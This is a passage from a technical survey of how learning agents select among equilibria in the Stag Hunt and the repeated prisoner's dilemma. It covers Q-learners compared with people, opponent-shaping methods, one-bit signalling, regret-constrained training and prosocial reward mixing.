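The minimum discount factor is 0.72 for $R = 32$, 0.40 for $R = 40$ and 0.08 for $R = 48$. In a laboratory, $\delta$ is the probability that another round follows. At these minimums, the game with $R = 32$ would last between three and four rounds on average, and the game with $R = 48$ would rarely go beyond one.

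Repeating the game adds good equilibria without removing the bad ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if both players defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone, however patient they are. Foerster and colleagues, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), note that the infinitely repeated version has infinitely many equilibria.

Once $\delta$ is above the minimum, the choice between grim trigger and always defecting is itself a Stag Hunt, with grim trigger in the place of hunting. The threshold $p^*$ from the Stag Hunt then gives the probability that the partner must play grim trigger for grim trigger to be the better choice:

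$$p^* = \frac{13}{13 + \dfrac{R - 50 + 25\delta}{1-\delta}}.$$

The 13 is what a player loses in the first round by cooperating with a defector. At $\delta = 0.75$ the threshold is 0.81 for $R = 32$ and 0.27 for $R = 40$. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, but it is much riskier when $R = 32$.

### People and Q-learners in the same repeated games

Kasberger and colleagues compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in twelve versions of this game, combining the three values of $R$ with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. Each Q-learner remembered only the last round. A pair trained until neither agent had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The researchers then stopped the learning and counted how often the agents cooperated over 1,000 rounds. They trained 1,000 new pairs for each version.

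The human data for eight treatments came from earlier laboratory studies. For the other four, Kasberger and colleagues recruited 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, who each played up to 15 repeated games, with a randomly drawn partner in each. The human figures cover every round, including those in which people were still learning.

The table gives the share of cooperative choices. The two columns for Q-learners differ in $\nu$, the expected number of times an agent visits each entry in its table of estimates through random exploration.

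| $\delta$ | $R$ | Threshold $p^*$ | People | Q-learners, $\nu = 20$ | Q-learners, $\nu = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | none | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
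| 0.90 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

With the standard setting, $\nu = 20$, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve treatments. The difference was statistically significant in eight: the six with $\delta$ of 0.75 or less, the one with $\delta = 0.9$ and $R = 32$, and the one with $\delta = 0.95$ and $R = 48$. Some of the other differences were also large. At $\delta = 0.9$ and $R = 40$ the gap was 41 points, but the data included only six independent groups of people, and most pairs of Q-learners ended up cooperating either nearly always or hardly at all.

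The largest gap between people and Q-learners is at $\delta = 0.75$ and $R = 40$. Cooperation is an equilibrium there, and grim trigger does better than always defecting if the partner is at least 27 per cent likely to play it. People cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the Q-learners almost never. A likely reason this low threshold was not enough for the Q-learners is that they don't begin with a choice between those two strategies. Early in training, each one faces a partner that acts mostly at random, so defecting earns a higher reward in every round. The partner has not yet learned to punish defection, so the Q-learner cannot learn to expect punishment.

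When $\delta = 0.95$ and $R$ is 40 or 48, more exploration raises the Q-learners' cooperation significantly above the human rate, by two to four percentage points, or by eight to fourteen if they also remember two or three rounds. In almost all the other games, it makes them cooperate less or leaves their cooperation at zero. Kasberger and colleagues found no single setting that made the Q-learners cooperate more than people across all the games.

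The Q-learners in the table also had an advantage over the people because each trained with the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues put the algorithms in groups of ten and drew new pairs after each repeated game, as in the laboratory, cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless $\delta$ was 0.95 and $R$ at least 40. Training also takes longer in larger groups, which may explain part of the drop.

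### How each side cooperates

We cannot tell from a cooperation rate which equilibrium the players reached, or whether they reached one. In the four treatments with $\delta \ge 0.9$ and $R \ge 40$, 83 to 95 per cent of people used some version of grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. Q-learners that kept the same partner sometimes learned tit-for-tat but hardly ever grim trigger.

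At $R = 48$ and $\delta \ge 0.9$, more than half of the Q-learners with the standard setting cooperated only if both players had just defected. Kasberger and colleagues call this strategy "win-shift-lose-shift". Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they earn an average of 36.5 per round instead of 48. It is never an equilibrium for both to play this way, because an agent that defects when its partner cooperates earns 50 instead of 48, and both defect in the next round either way. The strategy became more common as $\delta$ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which is why the Q-learners' cooperation rate fell from 66 to 60 per cent.

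The pattern can arise by accident. Suppose both agents defect in every state. Each keeps earning 25, so its estimate of the return from defecting after mutual defection may drift down until cooperating looks better. If both switch at about the same time, each earns 48, which reinforces the switch. The pattern survives if the agents seldom try defecting alone. When Kasberger and colleagues kept the exploration rate at 5 per cent or more in every round, the pattern became rarer but did not disappear.

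With $\nu$ of 100 or more, the most common strategy in the four most cooperative treatments was "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players have just chosen the same action. Two such players cooperate all the time, and after a lone defection both defect once and then return to cooperation, so a single mistake does little harm. The punishment lasts only one round, and whether it deters defection depends on $R$. A player who defects once earns $50 + 25\delta$ over two rounds instead of $R + R\delta$, so the strategy is an equilibrium from $\delta = 0.67$ for $R = 40$ and from 0.09 for $R = 48$, but never for $R = 32$. Kasberger and colleagues also describe it as an equilibrium at $R = 32$ and $\delta = 0.95$, which is incorrect given these payoffs, and contrast this with the 92 per cent of highly exploratory Q-learners that always defected there. Grim trigger could still have sustained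 cooperation in that game, but these agents did not learn it.

When Q-learners trained in groups of ten with changing partners, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. How partners are matched during training therefore affects which equilibrium Q-learners reach, even when the payoffs and learning rule stay the same.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

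An independent learner treats its partner's policy as fixed while it computes each update. LOLA, a method from Foerster and colleagues, instead lets an agent take into account how its own policy will affect the partner's next update. The agent still maximises only its own return.

Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be player 1's expected return when the two players' policies have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An ordinary policy-gradient learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1$ and holds $\theta_2$ constant. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent first predicts the gradient step that player 2 is about to take, and then evaluates its own return after that step:

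$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big), \qquad \Delta\theta_2(\theta_1) = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

Here $\eta$ is player 2's learning rate. The predicted step depends on $\theta_1$, because what player 2 learns depends on what player 1 does. When player 1 differentiates this expression, the chain rule produces an extra term, which is the effect of $\theta_1$ on player 2's step multiplied by the effect of that step on player 1's return.

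The Stag Hunt with $g = -2$ shows what the extra term does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the players' probabilities of hunting, and suppose they adjust these probabilities directly. Player 2's gradient is $4x_1 - 3$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ its next step is $0.4x_1 - 0.3$. If player 1 raises its probability of hunting by one percentage point, player 2's next step increases by 0.4 points. An ordinary learner as player 1 follows the gradient $4x_2 - 3$, while the opponent-aware learner follows $4x_2 + 3.2x_1 - 4.2$.

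Suppose both players start with the same probability of hunting. Two ordinary learners end up hunting only if that probability is above 0.75, while two opponent-aware learners need it to be above 0.58. If only player 1 is opponent-aware, the threshold is about 0.63, so in this small game one agent can achieve most of the improvement alone.

Opponent-aware learning depends on the partner learning as predicted. Suppose player 2 always hunts half the time and never updates. Foraging then earns player 1 an average of 1, and hunting earns an average of 0. An opponent-aware learner that starts with a hunting probability above 0.69 will still learn to hunt, because its updates assume that player 2 will respond.

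In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents that remembered the last round learned something close to tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, so agents that settle on tit-for-tat lose half as much per round as agents that always defect.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes that the agent knows its partner's learning rule, it relies on second derivatives that are very noisy when estimated from samples, and it counts only the immediate effect on the partner's update. A later method, M-FOS, avoids these problems by treating the partner's whole course of learning as a second, slower game. The agent learns to play that game by trial and error, so it can aim at long-term effects.

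Another successor, Advantage Alignment, replaces the second derivatives with a simpler calculation, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. An action's advantage is how much its return exceeds the policy's average return. The agent multiplies the other players' advantages by a discounted sum of its own past advantages, then adds the result to its own advantage. It therefore favours actions that help the others if play has recently gone well for it, and actions that hurt them if play has gone badly. The method works with more than two agents, continuous actions and incomplete information about the state, but an agent needs estimates of the other players' advantages, which require some knowledge of their rewards.

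### A larger basin for the better equilibrium

Shcherbinin and colleagues directly measured whether opponent-aware learning leads agents to a better equilibrium. They used Meta-MAPG, a method Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. The method takes several future updates into account and adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects the other agents' updates.

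On the same grid of starting points, ordinary policy gradient led to mutual hunting in 27.0 per cent of cases and Meta-MAPG in 42.6 per cent. The gains lay along the boundary between the two basins. At 72 of the 441 starting points, Meta-MAPG usually reached mutual hunting and policy gradient usually did not, and the reverse was true at none. The size of the mutual-hunting basin also depends on the weight $\lambda$ that agents give the correction. When Shcherbinin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 5, the share of starting points that led to mutual hunting rose from 29.8 to 62.8 per cent.

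They then removed the corrections one at a time, with 100 runs of each version:

| Learning rule | Mutual hunting in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning correction had no effect by itself, and the peer-learning correction produced all of the gain in the Stag Hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between 32 and 37 per cent is within the margin of error. Even with both corrections, most runs in either game did not reach the better outcome.

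At an equilibrium, each agent's own gradient is zero, so the own-learning correction is zero too. The peer-learning correction generally is not, because an agent can still gain by changing what its partner learns. Agents that keep using it may therefore settle slightly away from an equilibrium of the original game, and the distance grows with $\lambda$. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that if the agents phase out the correction after entering the basin of a good equilibrium, ordinary policy gradient converges to that equilibrium.

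Phasing out the correction as a precaution made no measurable difference in the experiment. Across 80 runs of the Stag Hunt, agents hunted together in 42.5 per cent of runs when they phased it out and 41.25 per cent when they kept it, compared with 31.25 per cent for ordinary policy gradient.

The advantage largely disappeared with neural networks. In the Overcooked layout where neither cook can make a dish alone, the median final return was zero for every version of the method. The version with only the peer-learning correction had the highest mean, 4.77 against 3.10 for independent learners, but nearly all of that mean came from a single run that reached 117. Four of the 25 independent runs learned to deliver soup, compared with none of the 25 runs that switched the correction off at a fixed time. Agents in a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma defected under every rule, and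 three other tasks showed no clear differences. These networks used a simplified form of the correction, so the results are weak evidence about how the exact method would perform at this scale.

All the agents in these experiments used the same learning rule, so Shcherbinin and colleagues did not test a Meta-MAPG agent paired with an ordinary learner.

### Agreement by one-bit signals

Agents that can exchange even very little information can select an equilibrium without influencing each other's learning. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) describe a procedure in which each agent observes the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and sends the others one bit at a time.

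Learning proceeds in phases. At the start of each phase, every agent picks one of its deterministic policies at random and follows it until the phase ends, apart from occasional random actions. It then uses its observations to estimate its policy's return and the best return it could have had against the same behaviour by the others. If its policy's return falls short of the best by more than a set tolerance, the agent sends "discontent". Otherwise it sends "content" with probability $\xi^{\,C - U_i}$ and "discontent" the rest of the time, where $U_i$ is its return, $C$ is an upper limit on returns and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. The probability of sending "content" therefore rises with the agent's return.

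All the agents are content at once only if the joint policy is an equilibrium, to within the tolerance. The probability that they are all content is the product of their individual probabilities, which are powers of $\xi$, so the exponents add. This probability therefore rises with the sum of everyone's returns, although no agent learns another's return. Each agent counts how often it used each policy when everyone was content, and finally commits to the one with the highest count.

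In a single round of the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$, take $C = 2$ and $\xi = 0.1$. If both players hunt, each earns the maximum of 2 and both are certain to send "content". If both forage, each earns 1 and sends "content" with probability 0.1, so both do with probability 0.01. If only one hunts, both could have done better by switching, and neither is content. Both players are therefore a hundred times as likely to send "content" after mutual hunting as after mutual foraging, even though foraging is risk-dominant.

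Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total welfare the agents lose relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from an error that depends on how much the agents randomise within a phase. The proof assumes that one equilibrium is strictly the best, that $\xi$ is small enough to separate it from the second best, and that phases are long enough for accurate estimates. A designer can choose a measure of welfare that makes the agents maximise the product of their returns instead of the sum, which favours more equal outcomes.

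Reaching the better equilibrium this way takes a very long search. In the test of equilibrium selection, three agents with three states and three actions had 27 policies each, which made 19,683 joint policies. They explored for a million phases of 250 steps, trying each joint policy about 50 times on average, and their welfare approached that of the best equilibrium. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so with ten states each agent would have 59,049.

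The procedure also depends heavily on the other players, who must all explore at the set times, hold a policy for a whole phase and report by the same rule. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that an agent that secretly uses a smaller $\xi$ gives its own return more weight in the choice of equilibrium. The method suits agents programmed by one designer, or by designers who have agreed on a protocol.

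### Steering towards an efficient correlated equilibrium

In *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026), agents aim for a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, when a joint action is drawn and each player is told its own part, no player gains by switching to a different action. The condition is stricter than for a coarse correlated equilibrium, where a player can only commit to an alternative before being told its action.

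The corresponding measure is swap regret, the amount a player would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it was used. If all players have low average swap regret, their average play is close to a correlated equilibrium, but this doesn't determine which one. Two agents that always forage in a Stag Hunt have no swap regret, since each would have done worse by hunting alone.

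Lee and colleagues therefore give the agents a second goal. During training, a central neural network observes all the agents and estimates their returns and regrets. Each agent then adjusts its policy to maximise the sum of everyone's returns, subject to a limit on every agent's regret. When an agent's regret exceeds the limit, the penalty for regret rises until the regret comes down. At first the penalty is off and the agents explore widely, because the network cannot estimate regret for actions they have never tried.

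In a Stag Hunt, the agents reached mutual hunting, while the standard algorithms tended towards the risk-dominant outcome. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents reached mutual cooperation. If players look only one round ahead, low swap regret cannot explain this cooperation, because defecting is always better and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Repetition may have helped, but so may the instruction to maximise the total. QMIX, a standard algorithm for teams with a common reward, also reached cooperation in that game.

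Lee and colleagues also tested the method in Harvest, where agents pick apples that regrow faster if other apples remain nearby. Over five runs, agents trained with it reached a collective reward of 134, against 117 for MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a central critic, and 94 for QMIX. MAPPO divided the apples more equally. In a separate chasing game, removing the regret limit lowered the reward from 12.6 to 10.9 and raised total regret from 482 to 510. The fall in reward is much smaller than the variation in reward between runs, and the rise in regret is about as large as the variation in regret, so it is unclear whether agents get more reward with the regret limit than by simply maximising the collective reward.

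This method leaves the game's rewards unchanged, but each agent maximises the sum of all agents' returns instead of only its own, which is close to training on a common reward. One designer must also train all the agents together, though each acts on its own observations after training.

### When the designer controls only one agent

One agent can sometimes align a selfish partner's interests with its own. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) starts from a property of tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A partner who defects against tit-for-tat gets ahead once, but the lead never grows because tit-for-tat defects in the next round. Over a long game, the two players' average payoffs are therefore nearly equal whatever the partner does. A partner who learns to raise its own average payoff also raises the other player's,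 and its highest achievable average payoff comes from mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat also works in the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$. A partner who has been foraging against tit-for-tat loses 3 in the first round of switching to hunting, because it hunts alone, and then gains 1 in every later round, because tit-for-tat hunts too. The switch is worthwhile once the partner's discount factor reaches 3/4.

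Tit-for-tat belongs to a family called zero-determinant strategies, which Press and Dyson discovered. A player who uses one fixes a linear relation between the two long-run payoffs, and the partner can only choose a point on that line. McAvoy and colleagues extended the idea to stochastic games. To make the payoffs equal, agent $X$ looks for a strategy and an auxiliary function $\psi$ of the state and its own action that satisfy, in every state and for every pair of actions,

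$$r_X - r_Y = \psi(s, x) - \delta\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s', x')] - (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s_0, x_0)].$$

Here $s'$ and $x'$ are the next state and $X$'s next action, and $s_0$ and $x_0$ are the first ones. When we add up the discounted rewards over the game, the second term of each round cancels the first term of the next, and the last term cancels what is left from the opening round, so the total difference in payoffs is zero whatever strategy $Y$ uses. Two neural networks can learn $X$'s strategy and $\psi$ by reducing the error in this equation after each step. $X$ never tries to increase its own payoff during this training.

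$X$ trained on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, playing one game of about 100 rounds against each of 100 random opponents in turn. It learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat. McAvoy and colleagues then computed the payoffs that any partner could obtain against it, and these lay almost exactly on the line from the payoffs for mutual defection to those for mutual cooperation. Training also worked in a version with two alternating states, each favouring a different player.

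A third game had two levels of cooperation. If both players cooperated mildly, each earned 2, and if both cooperated fully, each earned only 1.5 because of the higher cost. Enforcing equal payoffs gave a selfish partner a reason to choose mild cooperation, which was better for both. McAvoy and colleagues also tried to enforce an unequal relation between the payoffs that no strategy can achieve exactly. The trained strategy still made mild cooperation the partner's best choice.

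Equal payoffs can still be low, since mutual defection lies on the same line. To reach higher payoffs, the partner has to keep learning and find the better outcomes on that line. In a harder game, where a prisoner's dilemma came up only occasionally between long stretches without any reward, payoffs rose on average when $X$ trained alongside a selfish policy-gradient learner. In some runs they fell, because the selfish agent failed to find the better policy even though $X$ had made it more rewarding.

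The method applies to two-player games in which the players could swap roles without changing the game. It requires less of the partner than the other methods do, since the partner can use any learning rule and doesn't need to know what $X$ is doing. But $X$ has to know both players' rewards while it trains.

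## What changes when an agent is also rewarded for its partner's payoff?

A designer who controls an agent's training can change the reward that the agent learns to maximise. In 2017 Peysakhovich and Lerer studied a simple way of doing this, which mixes the partner's payoff into the agent's own:

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j.$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is its partner's, and $\alpha$ is the prosociality weight. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it weights both payoffs equally, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call fully prosocial, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is selfless and maximises only its partner's payoff. The game itself stays the same, and each agent's payoff in it is still $R_i$.

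### A lower threshold for hunting

Two players who choose the same action in a Stag Hunt earn the same payoff, so mixing their payoffs has no effect. It matters when they choose differently. A lone hunter gets $g$ while its partner gets $c$, so a prosocial hunter's training reward is $(1-\alpha)g + \alpha c$. A prosocial forager whose partner hunts alone has a training reward of $(1-\alpha)c + \alpha g$. With $g = -2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent learns from these numbers:

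| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Forage** | −0.5 | 1 |

A selfish agent would get −2 for hunting alone and 1 for foraging beside a hunter, instead of −0.5 in both cases. The prosocial agent therefore loses less when it hunts alone, and it also loses when it forages and leaves its partner to hunt alone.

If the agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability $p$, hunting is worthwhile when

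$$ph + (1-p)\big[(1-\alpha)g + \alpha c\big] \;\ge\; p\big[(1-\alpha)c + \alpha g\big] + (1-p)m.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the new threshold:

$$p^*(\alpha) = \frac{m - g - \alpha(c-g)}{h + m - c - g}.$$

The denominator is the same as for a selfish agent, and the numerator falls linearly as $\alpha$ rises. In this game the threshold is $(3 - 3\alpha)/4$, which falls from 0.75 for a selfish agent to 0.5 at $\alpha = 1/3$ and 0.375 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

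The same threshold applies to policy-gradient learners. When $c = m$, as here, a fully prosocial agent's threshold is half the selfish one, so it is below one half for any $g$. If two fully prosocial softmax agents start by hunting half the time and follow exact gradients, they will therefore learn to hunt, however large the penalty for hunting alone.

### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's $\alpha$ enlarges the basin of attraction of mutual hunting. They also prove that, if even one player's $\alpha$ is high enough, learning leads to mutual hunting from every starting point at which neither player is certain what the other will do. That happens once the threshold reaches zero, at

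$$\alpha^* = \frac{m-g}{c-g}.$$

From then on the prosocial agent hunts whatever it expects, and its selfish partner does best by hunting too.

In the example game $\alpha^*$ is 1, so only a selfless agent is sure to hunt. Hunting beside a committed forager lowers the agent's payoff by $m - g$ and raises the forager's by $c - m$, which is zero here. A fully prosocial agent hunts regardless of what its partner does only if $c + g \ge 2m$, meaning that one player hunting alone does not lower the total payoff. Kimbrough and Lu's Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, meets this condition, and its $\alpha^*$ is 1/3. A reward that penalises guilt has a similar limit. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that such a reward can leave mutual hunting as the only pure equilibrium, but only if $c > m$.

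The theorem extends to symmetric two-player games with more than two actions if every pair of actions forms a Stag Hunt and the only pure equilibria are those where both players choose the same action.

Below $\alpha^*$, a prosocial agent can still get a selfish partner to hunt by hunting alone for longer. Suppose that after each round both players move their beliefs a tenth of the way towards what the other just did. The first player starts out 80 per cent sure that its partner will hunt, and the second starts at 50 per cent. If both are selfish, the first hunts alone once, its belief drops to 72 per cent, below the selfish threshold of 75 per cent, and both forage from then on. If the first is fully prosocial, it keeps hunting while its belief is above 37.5 per cent. After seven rounds its belief has fallen to 38 per cent, but the partner's has risen to 76 per cent, just above the partner's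 unchanged threshold, and the partner starts hunting for purely selfish reasons.

The shares below are for independent starting beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column applies when beliefs move in very small steps, each proportional to the distance left.

| Fully prosocial agents | Both start above their thresholds | Both start below | One above, one below | End up hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
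| None | 6% | 56% | 38% | 8% |
| One | 16% | 28% | 56% | 31% |
| Two | 39% | 14% | 47% | 78% |

One prosocial agent nearly quadruples the share of pairs that end up hunting, although most pairs still forage. The prosocial agent itself earns more whenever it tips the pair into hunting, because each player earns 2 at the hunting equilibrium and 1 at the foraging equilibrium. In the example above, it first hunts alone for seven rounds, earning 3 less in each than it would by foraging. It needs 21 rounds of joint hunting to make up that loss.

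Evolution can favour prosocial preferences. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models a population whose members differ in how much weight they give to others' payoffs. In a Stag Hunt, the population evolves until everyone always cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives each individual the highest payoff.

### From two players to five

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the idea on pairs of softmax policy-gradient agents in the two-action Stag Hunt, with several values of $g$. Each agent had an $\alpha$ of either 0 or 0.5 and a random starting policy. Pairs with a prosocial member hunted together more often than pairs without one, though not always. One prosocial agent was almost as effective as two.

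How much a second prosocial agent helps depends on the payoffs and the learning rule. The belief learners in the table above did much better with two. For softmax agents that both start at exactly one half, with equal learning rates and exact gradients, one fully prosocial agent is enough only if $g$ is above −1. With $g = -2$, the selfish agent gives up on hunting before the prosocial agent hunts reliably enough to make hunting worthwhile for it.

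In the next experiment, five agents played on a network. Each chose one action per round and used it against every agent it was connected to. In a star network, one central agent is connected to four others, each connected only to it. Making just the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even several prosocial agents often failed to help.

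The difference comes from what each selfish agent observes. In the star, an outer agent's payoff depends only on what the centre does, so it has enough reason to hunt if the centre hunts reliably. In the full network with $g = -2$, a selfish agent needs its four neighbours to hunt 75 per cent of the time on average. If one of them always hunts and the other three hunt half the time, the average is only 62.5 per cent.

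The third experiment used the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 5 and receive

$$A \cdot \min_j e_j - e_i.$$

The lowest effort in the group determines the benefit everyone receives, and each player's own effort is deducted from its payoff. If $A$ is above 1, the best equilibrium is for all five players to choose 5, but any effort level they all share is also an equilibrium. Here a prosocial agent's reward combined its own payoff with the group's average. Even when all five agents were prosocial and $A$ was high, they coordinated poorly.

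Sharing rewards does little here because extra effort is wasted unless everyone else also chooses more. Let $q$ be the probability that all four others choose a level above the agent's current one. Raising its effort by one then takes 1 from the agent's payoff and adds an expected $qA$ to every player's. A selfish agent gains if $qA > 1$. A prosocial agent, which gives equal weight to its own payoff and the group average, gains if $qA > 0.6$, because it gives less weight to the 1 it loses. If the others choose at random among the six levels, the chance that all four choose 5 is 1 in 1,296. A selfish agent therefore gains by moving from 4 to 5 only if $A$ is above 1,296, and a prosocial agent only if $A$ is above about 778. Once all five have settled on a low level, $q$ is zero and no agent gains by raising its effort first, however much weight it gives to the others' payoffs.

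### Games with many states

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained neural-network agents on four two-player games in which hunting or foraging requires a whole policy rather than a single action. The first three games take place on a five-by-five grid, and the fourth is a version of the Atari game Pong.

| Game | Risky policy | Safe policy | What happens if only one takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
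| Markov Stag Hunt | Step on the stag together, for 5 points each | Pick plants, for 1 point each time | The lone hunter loses points |
| Harvest | Let plants mature, after which picking one gives both players 2 points | Pick young plants, for 1 point to the picker | The partner takes the plants first |
| Escalation | Keep stepping on the marked square together, for 1 point each time | Stop early | The player who continued loses points in proportion to the length of the streak |
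| Escalation Pong | Keep the rally going, for 1 point each per hit | Let the ball pass early | The other player loses points in proportion to the number of hits |

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared pairs with zero, one or two prosocial agents, again with $\alpha = 0.5$. In the Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, they trained the agents for 200,000 episodes. They measured success by the payoff to "our agent", the one a designer would control, so an agent that merely sacrificed itself for its partner would have scored badly.

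Prosocial rewards raised this payoff in all four games, and a larger penalty for failed coordination lowered it. Prosocial rewards had the weakest effect in the Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest version of Harvest. In the two Escalation games, the payoff changed smoothly with risk and prosociality because agents can settle on any length of streak. Prosocial rewards also directly address the cause of failure in these games, which is that a selfish agent loses nothing when it breaks a streak. A fully prosocial agent's reward includes half of its partner's penalty.

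Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what agents discover while exploring. In Harvest, agents that move at random often come across mature plants, and if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait as well. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent, which is likely to step on it while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to stay away. If both are prosocial, each also has a reason to join a partner who would otherwise face the stag alone. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, even with fairly large penalties, because they hardly ever reached it together.

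A fully prosocial agent in Harvest risks almost nothing by leaving a young plant. If its partner takes the plant, the agent's training reward is half a point, the same as if it had taken the plant itself. In the Markov Stag Hunt, a fully prosocial agent that hunts alone still has half of its penalty in its training reward, with no gain to its partner to offset it.

### Later tests

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) gave both agents a shared reward in Monster-Hunt, a game adapted from the Markov Stag Hunt. In the original game, each agent gets 5 when they catch the monster together, loses 2 for meeting it alone and gets 2 for an apple. Agents trained on the shared reward did significantly worse than agents trained with the paper's method. That method trains many pairs on randomly altered rewards, picks the pair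 that does best in the original game and continues training it on the original rewards.

Some of the altered rewards removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone, which sharing payoffs can't do. If one agent loses 2 and the other gains nothing, their total still falls by 2, so exploring agents learn to avoid the monster before they learn to catch it together.

Tang and colleagues had more success with shared rewards in a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where two agents grow by eating smaller cells and can also eat each other. With the original, selfish rewards, ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to hunt apart. With a fully shared reward, they reliably learned to hunt together, and each earned 3.8 as measured by the original rewards. Further training on the original rewards raised this to 4.3, and the agents still cooperated. A designer may therefore need a prosocial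 reward only until the agents are close enough to the better equilibrium for selfish training to lead them there.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, object that a prosocial reward requires someone who can impose it on the agents. They let selfish agents give each other reward instead. They also measured how often selfish deep Q-learners learn to hunt in the same Stag Hunt. Of 1,024 pairs, 25.4 per cent learned to hunt when $g = -2$, 8.6 per cent when $g = -6$ and none when $g = -10$. With $g = -6$ and a fully connected network, the share fell to 7.8 per cent for three agents and 5.1 per cent for four.

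But selfish agents don't always fail in the grid games. For *The Evolution of Trust*, Nesterov-Rappoport (2022) built open-source versions of the Markov Stag Hunt, Harvest and Escalation and trained selfish deep Q-learners on them. In Escalation, the agents made little progress for about 15,000 episodes and then learned to sustain long streaks. In the Markov Stag Hunt with the larger of two penalties, they began to seek out the stag halfway through training. The thesis shows only one run for each setting and does not test prosocial rewards, so it is not a replication, but its results suggest that some apparent failures are slow learning.

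Training on a shared reward does not make agents more cooperative in every situation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in groups of up to nine agents that all received the same reward. In tests of collective action, the agents' cooperation did not improve uniformly and varied with the incentives and enforcement in each situation.

### Shaping rewards without the partner's payoff

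Nine years before Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also changed one agent's training reward to lead a selfish partner towards cooperation. Their bonus did not depend on what the partner earned. They gave every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and added

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the agent's reward whenever the game moved from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, each potential cancels against the next and only the first remains. The bonuses therefore leave the best policy against any fixed partner unchanged. For a Q-learner, they have the same effect as starting with different estimates. A prosocial reward moves the boundary between the basins of attraction, whereas this kind of shaping moves the agent's starting point.

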